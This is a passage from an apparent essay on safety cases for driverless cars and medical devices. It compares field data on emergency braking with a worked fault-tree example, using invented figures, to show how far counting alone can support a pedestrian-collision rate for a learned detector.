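Driverless-car companies don't seem to publish how often their monitors catch a failure or raise a false alarm. The closest large field record is for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, which backs up a human driver instead of a planner. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, compared millions of cars with and without the feature. Emergency braking reduced crashes into the back of another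 vehicle by about half, and the newest models did slightly better than the oldest. Systems that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%.

These percentages are far below the 99.9% in the earlier example, where the detector could miss one encounter in 67,000. If c is 50%, it can miss only one in 33 million, a requirement barely easier to meet than with no backup. The percentages aren't estimates of c for a driverless car, since many of the systems work poorly at night and the study doesn't count braking that only made a crash less severe. A robotaxi's second channel should do much better than a cheap camera in a family car, but its developers would have to show how much better.

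Medical devices such as the Jewel wearable defibrillator have better measurements because regulators ask for them. Some also have simple safeguards, such as the rule that overrides Medtronic's heart-monitor filter when a patient reports symptoms. This rule works because the patient's report is a second source of information that takes almost nothing to obtain and doesn't share the network's errors.

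### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case connects these pieces of evidence to a claim about the whole system. Dong and colleagues begin by listing hazards systematically. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to divide the system's target among its components. Suppose that the target for hitting pedestrians is the pacemaker rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that developers have this (invented) evidence:

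| Claim | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that need a reaction | 1 an hour | Fleet logs |
| Detector misses the pedestrian | 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 300 misses in 3 million recorded encounters |
| Second channel misses the same pedestrian | Under 1% of the detector's misses | The second channel detected all 300 |
| Fallback fails to stop the car in time | Under 1% of handovers | Proof of the braking controller, and 300 successful track tests |

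If every collision causes harm, the rate is at most about 10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The second channel and the fallback make the system 50 times safer than the detector alone, but the supported rate is still more than 130 times the target. To reach the target, the developers would have to reduce both 1% figures to about 0.0075%. To show this for the second channel by counting, they would need 40,000 detector misses, none of them shared by the second channel, which would take about 400 million encounters. Testing the whole system directly would take only 200 million encounters.

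The safety case can therefore support the pacemaker rate only with evidence that doesn't come from counting. For the fallback, engineers can prove that the controller issues the right braking command, and they understand the physics of brakes and tyres well enough to extend the results of 300 track tests to other speeds and loads. For the second channel, they can argue from physics that darkness doesn't affect lidar. They can also collect difficult encounters deliberately, such as people in dark clothing at night, to obtain 40,000 misses much sooner. But the result then depends on whether those encounters resemble the ones in which the detector will fail on the road, which no calculation can establish.

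The same kind of judgement is needed to decide that the list of hazards is complete, that the braking assumptions fit the roads, and that the verification tool has no fault that matters. As a check, the National Academies suggest having teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results. Good agreement is encouraging, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

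The evidence in a pacemaker's safety case is tied more closely to the device than the evidence for a learned component is. A University of Pennsylvania project built a prototype pacemaker from Boston Scientific's specification and traced each step its model can take to the paragraph of the requirements that justifies it. A reviewer who doubts a step can read that paragraph and object. The monitor and the braking controller in a driverless car could have the same kind of record, but the pedestrian detector couldn't, because its requirements are the training images. Reviewers can only examine those images and judge whether they are enough like what the car will see on the road.
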